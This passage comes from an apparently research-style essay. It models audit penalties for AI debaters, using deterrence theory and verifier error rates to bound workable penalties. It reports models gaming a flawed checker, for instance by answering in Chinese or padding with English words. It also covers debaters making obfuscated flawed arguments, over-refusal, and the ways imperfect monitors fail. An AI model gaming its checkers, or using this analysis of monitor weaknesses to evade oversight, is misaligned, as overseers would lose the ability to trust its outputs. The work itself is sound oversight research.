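For example, suppose debaters have 1,000 opportunities to make a flawed 100-step argument and 1,000 to make a sound one, with the gains D and H spread evenly between 0 and 4. With the same auditor and audit rate, each point added to the penalty stops about 19 flawed arguments and 10 sound ones. If a sound argument helps the trainers as much as a flawed one harms them, the increase is worthwhile. If there are 3,000 sound opportunities instead, each point stops about 19 flawed arguments and 30 sound ones, which is overdeterrence. In either case, a penalty of about 53 stops all the flawed arguments and about half of the sound ones, so any further increase can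 only do harm.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reports a similar turning point in a simulation where a firm audits applicants who may have gamed its selection test. The audits wrongly flag 22% of the honest applicants they check. Accuracy and welfare peak when the firm audits just enough to deter gaming, because with fewer audits it admits gamers and with more it excludes qualified people.

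Kaplow's reasoning needs one change to apply to debate. He counts the benefits to the people who act, including offenders, as part of social welfare, so in his model the first useful acts to disappear are the ones that benefit people least. Trainers, however, have no reason to value a debater's reward for its own sake. They care about what an argument is worth to the people who will rely on it, and H, the argument's advantage in reward over the simple alternative, may be a poor guide to that. The first sound arguments to disappear are those with the smallest H. If a judge is nearly as happy with an evasive answer, a sound complex argument has a small H however valuable it is.

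### Vague standards and excess caution

Legal writers also use "overdeterrence" for a different effect, more clearly called "overcompliance", in which people carry on with an activity but take more care than is worthwhile. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) traces it to vague rules such as "reasonable care". In its example, a railway's sparks may set fire to nearby fields. The railway can choose any level of risk x but doesn't know how much risk a court will allow. If the court finds the risk too high, the railway pays for all the harm.

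Let L(x) be the expected harm at risk x, and F(x) the probability that the court finds the railway liable. At the socially best level of risk, x*, the railway's profit from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

The first term is positive because the railway has some chance of not paying for the extra harm, which encourages it to take too little care. The second term arises because extra risk also makes the railway more likely to pay for everything, and this encourages too much care. Either term can be larger. Calfee and Craswell show that too much care is likely even if courts err equally often in both directions, unless the best level of risk is close to zero. Risk aversion makes the railway take still more care.

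An audit penalty S resembles a fixed fine because it is the same for a small fatal error as for a glaring one. Calfee and Craswell find that the right fixed fine equals the marginal harm divided by the marginal change in the probability of punishment. Becker's simpler rule, which divides the total harm by the total probability, gives the same answer only when people have two options. A debater has many, because it can justify each step in more or less detail.

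Suppose that spelling out a standard lemma lowers the chance that an audit flags a sound argument from 20% to 18%. If trainers audit one debate in a hundred with a penalty of 500, including the lemma lowers the debater's expected penalty by 0.1. With a penalty of 5,000 it lowers it by 1.0, so the debater will include the lemma even if it takes many more words or tries the judge's patience much more. Unlike chilling, this keeps the argument in the debate but makes it longer. Since longer arguments draw more false flags, the added detail may fail to reduce the risk of one.

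People take extra care only if they can predict its effect. Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested this in a laboratory by making the location of a legal standard more or less variable. Participants overcomplied only when the variability was low, and shifted to undercompliance as it increased. A debater that can't predict what its auditor will object to has similarly little reason to improve its arguments, and may do better to cheat or stop arguing.

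### Stealing under a court that makes mistakes

Data from real courts rarely show how wrongful convictions affect crime, because nobody knows how many there are. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) therefore set the error rates themselves in a laboratory game. Students at the University of Milan–Bicocca each decided whether to take €10 from an anonymous partner. Thieves kept the €10 but paid a €10 fine if the "court" caught them, and the court sometimes fined people who hadn't stolen. Players knew both error rates.

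In the first study, 48 students made the choice repeatedly under different conditions. When the court made no mistakes, so that stealing brought no profit, 29.2% stole. This rose to 81.3% when the court let half of the thieves go, 86.5% when it caught every thief but fined half of the honest players, and 77.1% when it made each mistake a quarter of the time. In all three conditions with errors, stealing paid €5 more than honesty on average. Both kinds of mistake increased theft sharply, much as the conventional account predicts.

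The gap between 81.3% and 86.5% was only marginally significant, so the researchers ran a second study in which 144 new students made one choice each. The researchers also varied how much money the player started with.

| Player's starting money | Thieves who escape the fine | Honest players fined | Players who stole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €10 | 50% | 0% | 75.0% |
| €10 | 0% | 50% | 91.7% |
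| €0 | 50% | 0% | 94.4% |
| €20 | 0% | 50% | 77.8% |

The first two rows suggest that wrongful fines encourage theft more than wrongful acquittals do, and the other two show that this is because of the risk of ending with nothing. An honest player who starts with €10 and pays a wrongful fine has nothing left, whereas a thief who pays the fine still has €10. For a risk-averse player, the first €10 matters more than the second. Starting with nothing exposes the thief to this risk, and starting with €20 removes it for the honest player. With these starting amounts, the theft rates swapped almost exactly. Once Rizzolli and Stanca accounted for this risk, the type of error made no significant difference, and they found no sign that people especially resent unjust punishment.

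These experiments test dilution but not chilling, because players could only choose whether to steal and had no useful activity to abandon. The fine was also no larger than the amount stolen. Risk aversion would matter more under proposals for rare audits, which involve penalties many times larger than the gain. A risk-averse debater would do more to avoid a rare penalty of 500 than one of 50 that came ten times as often.

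### From people to trained models

Dilution also occurs in training, even if the debater neither foresees nor fears a penalty, because training makes behaviour more likely when it has earned above-average reward. In a common method, trainers score several answers to the same question and compare each score with the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* reports that scoring mistakes then multiply the learning signal by one minus the sum of two rates, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers and the rate at which it rejects right ones. In audit terms, these rates are 1 − β and α, so the factor is 1 − (1 − β) − α, or β − α, the same as in the theory of courts.

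Some training runs fit the prediction that wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances do similar damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%. Raising only the wrongful rejection rate to 50% gave 0.896, and raising only the wrongful acceptance rate to 50% gave 0.878. With both at 50%, the score fell to 0.781. Almost all the runs shared one random seed, so small differences mean little, but a high rate of either error alone seems to do little harm to training.

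Risk aversion carries over less well, because training usually aims to raise the average reward, as *RiskPO* (2025) notes in offering an alternative. But trainers can change this. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that improves a model's average reward over only its worst responses. A debater trained this way would give up sound complex arguments at lower penalties than a risk-neutral one.

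Tests of finished models give mixed evidence on how risk-averse they are. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and found that recent OpenAI models were nearly risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 was even more so, with very high rates of refusal. But *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models and found that their choices between lotteries didn't predict how risky their advice was on real people's dilemmas, whereas their answers to survey questions about risk did. Neither study trained a model under a penalty, which is the case that matters for debate.

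Simply telling a model about penalties may not deter it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one AI agent, instructed to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish others raised people's final contributions to a common fund by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of AI agents. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, the models that chose the report with the highest payoff did so much less reliably when they had to work out the incentive from a description of the audit policy. In all three cases the models only read about the penalty, whereas a training penalty changes a model's weights.

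People also respond to the moral condemnation and stigma that come with punishment. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) found that stealing fell most under a severe procedure with non-monetary sanctions, perhaps because severe procedures and non-monetary sanctions convey condemnation better than lenient procedures and fines. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, argues that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful and so reduce its stigma. A training penalty has no obvious counterpart to either effect.

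Training reproduces the part of chilling that depends on predictable mistakes. A model can learn to avoid whatever triggers a checker's systematic errors, but not its random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case, a checker that rejected every answer written in English. One model, Qwen, learned to give its correct answers in Chinese, while another, OLMo, fooled the language detector by adding repetitive English words to its correct answers. A debater whose auditor systematically flags long arguments can avoid the penalty by keeping its arguments short, but some correct conclusions have no short argument that a judge could follow.

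## How audit error caps the penalty

The rate at which auditors wrongly flag sound arguments limits how heavy a penalty can be before debaters abandon those arguments. The limit follows from a short calculation for a debater that cares only about its average reward and faces penalties but no bonuses. (Bonuses come up in a later section.)

### The penalty window

A flawed complex argument gains the debater D and costs it qβS on average. It stops paying once qβS reaches D, so the smallest penalty that deters it, the penalty floor, is

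S = D/(qβ).

A sound complex argument gains H and costs qαS on average. It remains worth making until qαS exceeds H, so the largest penalty that doesn't chill it, the penalty ceiling, is

S = H/(qα).

The penalties between the floor and the ceiling make up the penalty window. It is open only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. The audit rate q appears in both and cancels, which leaves

β/α ≥ D/H.

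If a flawed argument gains k times as much as a sound one, auditors must flag flawed arguments at least k times as often as sound ones.

Suppose the winner of a debate gets 1 point and the loser gets 0. On one question, a debater defending a false answer would always lose with a short argument but wins with an obfuscated one, so D = 1. On another, a debater defending the true answer would win 70% of the time with a short argument and always wins with a complex one, so H = 0.3. Auditors check one debate in fifty (q = 0.02) and flag 60% of the flawed arguments they check (β = 0.6). The floor is 1/(0.02 × 0.6), or about 83.

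If the auditors also flag 5% of sound arguments, the ceiling is 0.3/(0.02 × 0.05) = 300, and any penalty from 83 to 300 deters the flawed argument without deterring the sound one. If they flag 25% of sound arguments, the ceiling falls to 60. A penalty of 60 still leaves the flawed argument profitable, and a penalty of 83 deters both arguments, so no penalty deters only the flawed one. With these gains and this detection rate, this is true whenever α exceeds 18%.

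If auditors never flag sound work, the penalty has no ceiling. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model an authority that audits people's claims, such as a US benefits agency checking that applicants own less than $2,000 in countable assets. In their model, an audit never penalizes a truthful claim. They prove that a larger penalty can then only help, because the authority can reduce its audits in proportion, which saves money and leaves every incentive unchanged. Their proof doesn't extend to auditors who sometimes flag truthful claims.

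The window also narrows as arguments get longer, because false flags accumulate. With the earlier formulas for α and β at a given length, and the same auditor (who wrongly objects to 0.5% of sound steps and catches a flawed step 60% of the time), the bounds are as follows:

| Steps | α | β | Floor | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.9% | 62% | 81 | 307 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 64% | 79 | 157 |
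| 30 | 14% | 65% | 76 | 107 |
| 45 | 20% | 68% | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| 100 | 39% | 76% | 66 | 38 |

At 46 steps the window is closed. A fixed penalty therefore works much like a limit on length. At a penalty of 100, a sound argument is worth making only if it has 32 steps or fewer, and at 300 the limit is 10. This assumes that H stays at 0.3 at every length. If longer sound arguments win more, the window can stay open at greater lengths, but at 100 steps H would have to be at least 0.52.

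Measured error rates leave very different amounts of room for the penalty. The next table compares four auditors from the studies by Recchia and colleagues and by Kong and colleagues. The other numbers are the same as in the example (q = 0.02, D = 1, H = 0.3), so the window is open if β/α is at least 3.3.

| Auditor and material | β/α | Floor | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, advanced proofs | 9.5 | 132 | 375 |
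| One clinician, medical answers | 5.5 | 114 | 188 |
| GPT-5.5 at highest effort, advanced proofs | 3.5 | 68 | 71 |
| o3-mini, graduate-level science | 2.2 | 52 | 34 |

GPT-5.5 caught almost twice as many flawed proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but it leaves hardly any room for a penalty because it also rejected about five times as many valid ones. On the doctoral-level proofs, it rejected about 47% of the valid ones. Even if it had caught every flawed proof at that level, the ratio of its detection rate to its false rejection rate would be only 2.1, which is too low to leave any room for a penalty.

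### One debater with three choices

So far, each debater has had one complex argument to weigh against the simple alternative. A debater that could make a sound argument, a flawed one or neither will choose whichever has the largest value:

- sound argument: H − qαS
- flawed argument: D − qβS
- simple alternative: 0

D can exceed H here too, because the author of a flawed argument can choose steps for how convincing they look and doesn't have to keep to true ones. The sound argument beats the simple alternative up to the same ceiling as before, H/(qα). It beats the flawed argument if

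S ≥ (D − H)/(q(β − α)).

When the window is open, this new floor is lower than the old one, because the penalty only has to make the flawed argument worth less than the sound one, rather than worth nothing. In the example with α = 5%, the floor drops from 83 to 64.

The condition for an open window is still the same. Some penalty satisfies both requirements only if (D − H)/(β − α) ≤ H/α. Multiplying out gives αD − αH ≤ βH − αH, which simplifies to β/α ≥ D/H.

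With α = 5%, the window is open, and the debater makes the flawed argument at penalties below 64, the sound one from 64 to 300, and neither above 300. With α = 25%, the window is closed, and the debater makes the flawed argument at penalties below 83 and neither above that, so it never makes the sound one. The window was also closed for the debater in the previous section who could gain 1.5 from a sound 100-step argument and 3 from a flawed one, and who made neither at a penalty of 50. A lighter penalty wouldn't have led that debater to make the sound argument, because D/H was 2 and β/α was only 1.9.

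Auditing more debates wouldn't have helped either, because raising q lowers the floor and the ceiling by the same factor. In the example with α = 5%, auditing one debate in five instead of one in fifty moves the window from 83–300 to 8.3–30, and auditing every debate moves it to 1.7–6. The ceiling is 3.6 times the floor in all three cases. More audits let trainers use a lighter penalty, but a window that is closed at one audit rate is closed at every rate. Only a change in D or H, or auditors who are better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones, can open it.

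### Debaters that are unsure of their own arguments

The ceiling of 300 applies to a debater that knows its argument is sound. An honest debater with a long argument usually can't be certain of that. Let c be the probability, in its own estimate, that the argument is sound. If the argument contains an accidental flaw, the opponent probably can't find it, so the debater gains H either way before any penalty. Its expected penalty is qS[cα + (1 − c)β], and it will argue only if this is no more than H. Rearranging gives the least confidence at which it will argue:

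c = (β − H/(qS))/(β − α).

The table gives this threshold for the running example (β = 0.6, H = 0.3, q = 0.02), with and without false flags.

| Penalty | Confidence needed, α = 0 | Confidence needed, α = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50% | 55% |
| 100 | 75% | 82% |
| 200 | 88% | 95% |
| 300 | 92% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | no confidence is enough |

The range of workable penalties is narrower when the honest debater is unsure. A debater that is 90% confident will argue if the penalty is at most 143, and one that is 80% confident will argue if it is at most 94. Below 76% confidence, any penalty large enough to deter the flawed argument also deters the honest debater.

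Long arguments make this worse, because small doubts about the steps add up. A debater that is 99% sure of each of 30 steps, with independent doubts, is only 74% sure of the whole argument. With the error rates for 30 steps, it would need to be 89% sure of the whole argument, or about 99.6% sure of each step, even at the lowest penalty that deters flawed arguments. That is more than the 99% that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask of a judge. The requirement may be higher, since auditors may find an accidental flaw more easily than a deliberately hidden one.

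Some of this caution is desirable. If a debater is only 60% sure of its argument, it will mislead the judge four times in ten, and trainers may well prefer it to say something simpler. A well-known proposal uses penalties for exactly this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) recommends that tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. A model with confidence c then expects to score

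c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

by answering, so it should answer only if it is more than t confident. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

This is the confidence formula above with H = 1 and a grader who checks every answer and never errs (q = 1, β = 1, α = 0). The only difference is how the penalty is counted. S also has to cancel the point an undetected wrong answer would have earned, so S is 10 where the test's penalty is 9. With an error-free grader, trainers can demand any confidence short of certainty. For example, a penalty of 99 sets the threshold at 99%, and a model that is certain will still answer.

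If the grader falsely flags 5% of right answers as wrong, a model that is certain of its answer has an expected score of 0.95 minus 5% of the penalty, which is negative for any penalty above 19. A penalty of 19 corresponds to a stated threshold of 95%, so at any higher threshold the best policy is never to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions the opposite error, in which graders that are themselves language models may sometimes score a wrong bluff as correct. That error makes the penalty weaker than intended, and a larger penalty can make up for it, but raising the penalty makes the effect of false flags worse.

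Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a penalty of L for errors creates the same incentives as a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining. At a penalty of 9, "I don't know" is in effect worth 90% of a right answer. Likewise, a heavy audit penalty in debate creates the same incentives as a large reward for the simple alternative.

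All of this assumes that a debater's confidence is accurate. Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring rule with each one. The models abstained more often as the stakes rose, but at the equivalents of penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. An overconfident debater would likewise keep arguing at penalties high enough that it should stay silent. Training can correct some of this overconfidence, though, and these models had only been told the scoring rule. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a rescaled version of the rule. When they raised the stated threshold from 10% to 90%, the model abstained on about 49% of questions, up from about 19%, and its accuracy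 on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is still short of 90%, but the model had learned to respond to the stakes.

### The over-penalization trap

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti derive a floor and a ceiling on the penalty for a firm that screens applicants. They call the danger of exceeding the best level the "over-penalization trap". In the simplest version of their model, qualified applicants pass the firm's test honestly, and unqualified ones can pass by faking a credential at some cost. The firm announces in advance how intensively it will audit. Its audits also flag honest applicants, at a fixed fraction of the rate at which they catch fakers. Everyone knows these rates and cares only about the average outcome.

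Suppose half of the applicants are qualified, acceptance is worth 1 point, and faking lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.3 points. Applicants whom an audit flags end up 6 points worse off than if the firm had accepted them, and audits flag honest applicants a fifth as often as fakers. With no audits, every unqualified applicant fakes and the firm judges only 50% of applicants correctly. Once audits catch 11.7% of fakers, faking is no longer worthwhile and accuracy rises to 98.8%. Further auditing only rejects more honest applicants, so accuracy gradually falls to 91.7%. Once audits are intense enough to catch 83% of fakers, honest applicants stop applying too, and accuracy drops back to 50%.

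The best policy is therefore to audit just enough to stop the faking, as in the earlier simulation. The theorem requires that this policy leave the firm better off than having no audits, and here it easily does.

The firm can also avoid the trap easily, since the range between 11.7% and 83% is wide. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that such a range always exists in their model. This is because someone who doesn't apply gets nothing, so H is the whole value of acceptance. A faker gets the same acceptance but has to pay for the fake, so D is smaller than H. Any audit that flags fakers more often than honest applicants therefore satisfies β/α ≥ D/H.

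In the running example, H is only 0.3 because an honest debater could fall back on a short argument for the true answer and win 70% of the time. If every short argument for the true answer were bound to fail, H would be 1, and the penalty window would run from 83 to 200 even if auditors flagged 25% of sound arguments.

That earlier simulation by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti gives honest applicants fallbacks too, worth between 0 and 0.9 when acceptance is worth 1. With its parameters, no audit rate deters every faker without also driving away some honest applicants. The honest applicant with the best fallback stops applying once the firm audits more than 7.6% of the time, but the faker who is hardest to deter, whose fake costs only 0.05, continues until the rate reaches 15.8%. By then, about 12% of the honest applicants have dropped out.

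The same work asks how a firm should divide a given amount of deterrence between frequent audits and severe penalties. Applicants respond only to the product of the two. Raising the penalty and cutting audits in proportion therefore saves money, as Becker argued, and the firm also wrongly rejects fewer honest people. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of a false accusation will therefore choose the most severe penalty it can. A social planner also counts what each wrongly accused person suffers, which the model assumes grows faster than the penalty itself. If the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the planner's best choice is

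√(2(ma + k)/(hma)),

where m is the share of applicants who are qualified, a is the false-flag rate as a fraction of the detection rate, k is the cost of audits and h is the weight the planner puts on the harm. With the values from one of their simulations (m = 0.5, a = 0.16, k = 0.12, h = 0.22), the planner would choose a penalty of about 4.8, while the firm would go to the maximum the simulation allows, 8. The gain from faking doesn't appear in the formula, so if faking becomes more tempting, the planner should audit more and leave the penalty alone.

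Trainers are in the firm's position. They may lose a good argument to a false flag, but the size of the debater's penalty doesn't itself hurt them. With a risk-neutral debater, they too would choose very rare audits and very severe penalties. The window limits only the product of the audit rate and the penalty, so it is no reason to keep the penalty itself small. Any such reason has to come from ways real debaters and auditors differ from the model.

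### When the assumptions fail

The calculation treats α and β as known, but trainers have only estimates of them. A penalty near either end of the window fails if the estimate is slightly off. In the example with α = 5%, a penalty of about 158, the geometric mean of 83 and 300, leaves the most room for error. It still works if the true α is as high as 9.5% or the true β is as low as 32%. With GPT-5.5's measured rates, even the best penalty would fail if the true α were about 21.4% instead of the estimated 21%.

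An accurate average can also mislead if auditors' errors cluster. In the earlier example of an auditor that doesn't know a convention used in a tenth of sound arguments, the average false-flag rate at 100 steps was 9.9%, which suggests a ceiling of about 150. But the ceiling is 15 for arguments that use the convention, and there is no ceiling for the rest. At a penalty of 100, a debater that can tell the two groups apart will stop making arguments that use the convention and keep making the others.

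Arguments also differ in the gains they offer. With α = 5%, a penalty of 100 deters flawed arguments that gain up to 1.2, but also sound ones that gain less than 0.1. Halving the penalty halves both thresholds. Whatever the penalty, the first threshold is β/α times the second, or 12 times in this case.

Some sound arguments gain almost nothing over a simple alternative, so no penalty can deter every flawed argument without also deterring some sound ones. The best penalty will probably leave some flawed arguments undeterred. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a similar conclusion for applicants who differ in how much they lose when caught. Unless audits are free, a firm with a single audit rate does best to deter only the applicants with the most to lose, so some remaining dishonesty isn't evidence that the audits have failed.

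Risk aversion can shift the window of workable penalties, but it doesn't close it. For instance, a debater might treat a loss of S as if it were S + 0.005S², so that a loss of 100 counts as 150. The old bounds of 83 and 300 then apply to the loss as the debater counts it, which puts the bounds on the actual penalty at 63 and 165. The bounds can't cross, because a larger penalty always feels worse to the debater. But trainers who assumed risk neutrality and chose a penalty of 200 would deter the sound argument without knowing why.

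For a risk-averse debater, frequent audits with light penalties also leave proportionally more room between the penalty floor and ceiling than rare audits with heavy ones. At an audit rate of one in five, the usable penalties for this debater would range from about 8 to 26, so the ceiling would be 3.3 times the floor instead of 2.6 times.

A more serious difficulty is that a debater in training has to learn the average penalty for a flawed argument from the penalties it happens to receive. With one debate in fifty audited and a penalty of 83, a flawed argument goes unpenalized 98.8% of the time and loses 83 points otherwise. With every debate audited and a penalty of 1.7, the average loss is the same, but the losses are small and frequent. To estimate that average equally well, the debater would need about 120 times as many debates under the rare audits. Since auditors check one in fifty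 of those debates, that means about two and a half times as many audits. Becker's saving from rare, heavy punishment therefore depends on offenders already knowing the odds.

The training method can also make the size of the penalty irrelevant. In GRPO, a widely used version of the group-average method described earlier, trainers also divide each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. He and colleagues show that if a group contains only two different scores, this division cancels the size of the difference between them. If an auditor flags one of eight arguments that would otherwise all earn the same score, the flagged argument gets a training signal of −2.65 whether the penalty is 50 or 5,000. Under those conditions, a heavier penalty can't make up for rarer audits, and it can't deter sound arguments any further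 either.

He and colleagues found that groups with three different scores were rare and became rarer during training. When they kept the division, the model abstained about equally often whatever penalty the question stated. Without it, the model learned to respond to the penalty, but the largest penalties dominated its updates and its abstention rate swung sharply during training. They steadied the rate by gradually shrinking all the rewards on questions with a high threshold, which doesn't affect whether answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

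The penalties in those experiments never exceeded 9. Scaling a debate penalty of 100 down to 1 in the same way would also reduce H from 0.3 to 0.003, so the advantage of a sound complex argument would contribute very little to what the debater learns.

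## Whether stricter proof makes heavy penalties safe

The penalty ceiling, H/(qα), depends on the false-flag rate, α, which trainers can partly control. Audits seldom prove that an argument is flawed, but they can find signs of a flaw, and trainers can decide how strong those signs must be before the auditor flags the argument. Raising this evidence threshold lowers α and so raises the ceiling. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) goes much further, arguing that the risk of punishing useful conduct by mistake is generally a reason to combine the largest penalty available with a strict standard of proof.

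### Fewer flags and a larger penalty

In Kaplow's model of chilling, an authority that wants more deterrence can scrutinize more acts, increase the penalty or accept weaker evidence. More scrutiny and larger penalties multiply the expected punishment for harmful and useful acts by the same factor. Accepting weaker evidence instead adds punishment in cases that used to fall just short of the threshold. Kaplow calls these cases "lower quality", meaning that innocent people make up a larger share of them than of the cases that courts already punished.

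The argument for heavy penalties reverses this step. The authority raises the threshold, so borderline cases go unpunished, and then raises the penalty until the expected punishment for a harmful act returns to its earlier level. Deterrence is unchanged, but the expected punishment for a useful act has fallen. The authority can repeat this until it reaches the largest penalty it can impose. If there is no largest penalty, it can continue forever and drive chilling towards zero.

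For audits, the move helps whenever

dα/dβ > α/β.

Suppose auditors check equal numbers of sound and flawed arguments. The right side is then the number of sound arguments they flag for each flawed one they flag. The left side is the same ratio among the arguments that only a slightly lower threshold would flag. Kaplow shows that the condition must hold if an authority has chosen both its scrutiny and its threshold well. Scrutiny costs more money than lowering the threshold, which is free, so the authority would pay for scrutiny only if lowering the threshold did more harm to useful conduct.

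Suppose, for example, that each audit scores the argument for evidence of a flaw. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for sound arguments and 2 for flawed ones. The table applies this to the running example (q = 0.02, D = 1, H = 0.3).

| Threshold | α | β | β/α | Penalty floor | Penalty ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84% | 5.3 | 59 | 95 |
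| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 22 | 100 | 659 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% | 118 | 315 | about 11,100 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 718 | 2,198 | about 474,000 |

At a threshold of 2, auditors flag flawed arguments 22 times as often as sound ones. When the threshold is lowered to 1, they flag another 34% of the flawed arguments and another 14% of the sound ones, a ratio of only 2.5.

With a threshold of 1, a penalty of 59 is just enough to deter the flawed argument, but it lowers the sound one's average payoff by 0.19, well over half of its gain of 0.3. With a threshold of 3, a penalty of 315 deters the flawed argument equally well and lowers the sound one's average payoff by less than 0.01. Trainers have to change both settings, because a penalty of 315 with the old threshold would also deter the sound argument, and a penalty of 59 with the new threshold would not deter the flawed one.

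This is consistent with the penalty window, because each threshold has its own window. Kaplow lets the authority reduce the rate of false flags as a fraction of the detection rate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti hold that fraction fixed, so their warning against over-penalization applies to trainers who raise the penalty without changing the auditor's threshold.

Kaplow notes that when enforcement takes the form of audits, stricter proof can have a drawback. If it brings useful acts back, there are more acts to audit, and the added cost can outweigh the gain. This seems a minor worry for debate, because trainers would be paying to audit a small share of sound arguments that they already wanted.

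Stricter proof can also increase the number of false flags while lowering their rate. Suppose debaters have 100,000 opportunities to make a sound argument, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the penalty is 1,000. At a threshold of 1, debaters make about 20,700 of these arguments and auditors wrongly flag about 66. Raising the threshold to 1.28 lowers α to 10%, so debaters make 50,000 of them and false flags rise to 100. A trainer who watched only the count would think the audits had become less accurate.

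A more important limit is that Kaplow assumes people know which kind of act they are choosing, and honest debaters often don't know whether their argument is flawed. If the penalty is just large enough to deter deliberately flawed arguments, a debater also loses 1 point on average for an accidental flaw, however strict the proof. With H = 0.3, an honest debater therefore needs to be at least 70% sure that its argument is sound, even if auditors never flag a sound argument. Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the confidence it needs from 86% to 71%, but raising it further can't lower that below 70%.

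Long arguments also need stricter proof than the table shows, because the table gives each argument a single score. Suppose the auditor instead scores each of 100 steps and flags the argument if any step exceeds the threshold. Sound steps score around 0, and a flawed argument has one step that scores around 2. At a threshold of 3, α is 13% and β is 26%, a ratio of only 2.1, so the window is closed. At a threshold of 4, the ratio is 8.2 and the window reopens, but only for penalties between about 1,940 and 4,740.

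### Mistakes made with full confidence

The normal curves build in the assumption that stronger evidence is always more reliable. Under them, a score of 3 is about 55 times as likely to come from a flawed argument as from a sound one, and a score of 5 is about 3,000 times as likely. Many of the false flags described earlier don't fit this pattern, because an auditor that doesn't know a convention, or that is given a false problem statement, can be completely sure of an error that isn't there.

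Suppose auditors condemn 1% of all arguments with full confidence, whatever their merit, and otherwise behave as before.

| Threshold | α | β | β/α | Penalty floor | Penalty ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.7% | 84% | 5.0 | 59 | 90 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 50.5% | 15.5 | 99 | 461 |
| 2.5 | 1.6% | 32% | 19.5 | 159 | 929 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 17% | 14.7 | 299 | 1,323 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 3.2 | 1,537 | 1,495 |

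The ratio now peaks at about 19.5, near a threshold of 2.5. Raising the threshold further discards genuine detections but keeps the confident mistakes, which make up a growing share of the flags. At a threshold of 4, the window has closed. The penalty is also capped again, because α can't fall below 1% and so no threshold can raise the ceiling above 1,500 at this audit rate.

Kaplow replies in a footnote that where stronger evidence isn't always more reliable, a single cutoff is the wrong rule, and the authority should punish first on whatever evidence best separates the guilty from the innocent. If confident mistakes always had a score of 10, trainers could learn to ignore that score and flag only arguments with scores in a middle range. That would work if confident mistakes looked different from confident detections, but if the auditor reports 100% certainty in both cases, trainers can't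 tell them apart.

There seems to be no published measurement of how often model auditors make such mistakes, but one earlier result gives a clue. The verifier that Kong and colleagues trained rejected 18.6% of valid proofs on a single run and 20.6% at least once in eight runs. If its average over those eight runs was also 18.6%, it must have rejected at least 4.6% of the valid proofs every time. Those proofs would have been rejected even if all eight runs had to agree to reject a proof. If α can't fall below 4.6%, the ceiling in the running example would be about 326.

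Confident mistakes can be about simple things. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that correctly identified a contract's term-and-renewal sentence as the main violation. The model judging the agent failed it for not flagging a punctuation slip instead. A human expert objected that the judge had ranked a typo above a three-year commercial lock-in. Asking for reasons may not expose such errors, because a judge that has to give its score first tends to commit to it and then generate a justification.

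An experiment on predicting criminal verdicts shows that extra strictness can fail badly. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a specialist model called LJPIV convicted 47.6% of innocent defendants and 97.6% of guilty ones. When the researchers added an agent that argued for the defence, LJPIV convicted 0.4% of each group (perhaps a single case in each), so a conviction no longer carried any information. The defence agent did better in the researchers' own system, where it cut convictions of the innocent from 38.8% to 23.2% and convictions of the guilty from 98.0% to 78.4%. In audit terms, β/α rose from 2.5 to 3.4. Adding a defence agent isn't the same as raising the threshold, but these results suggest that trainers should measure β/α at each level of strictness before they count on it to rise.

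### How large a penalty training can use

Kaplow's approach also requires that the penalty can be raised. Courts can't usefully raise a fine beyond what the offender can pay. Trainers can subtract any number from a debater's reward, but a larger penalty only helps if the debater learns from it.

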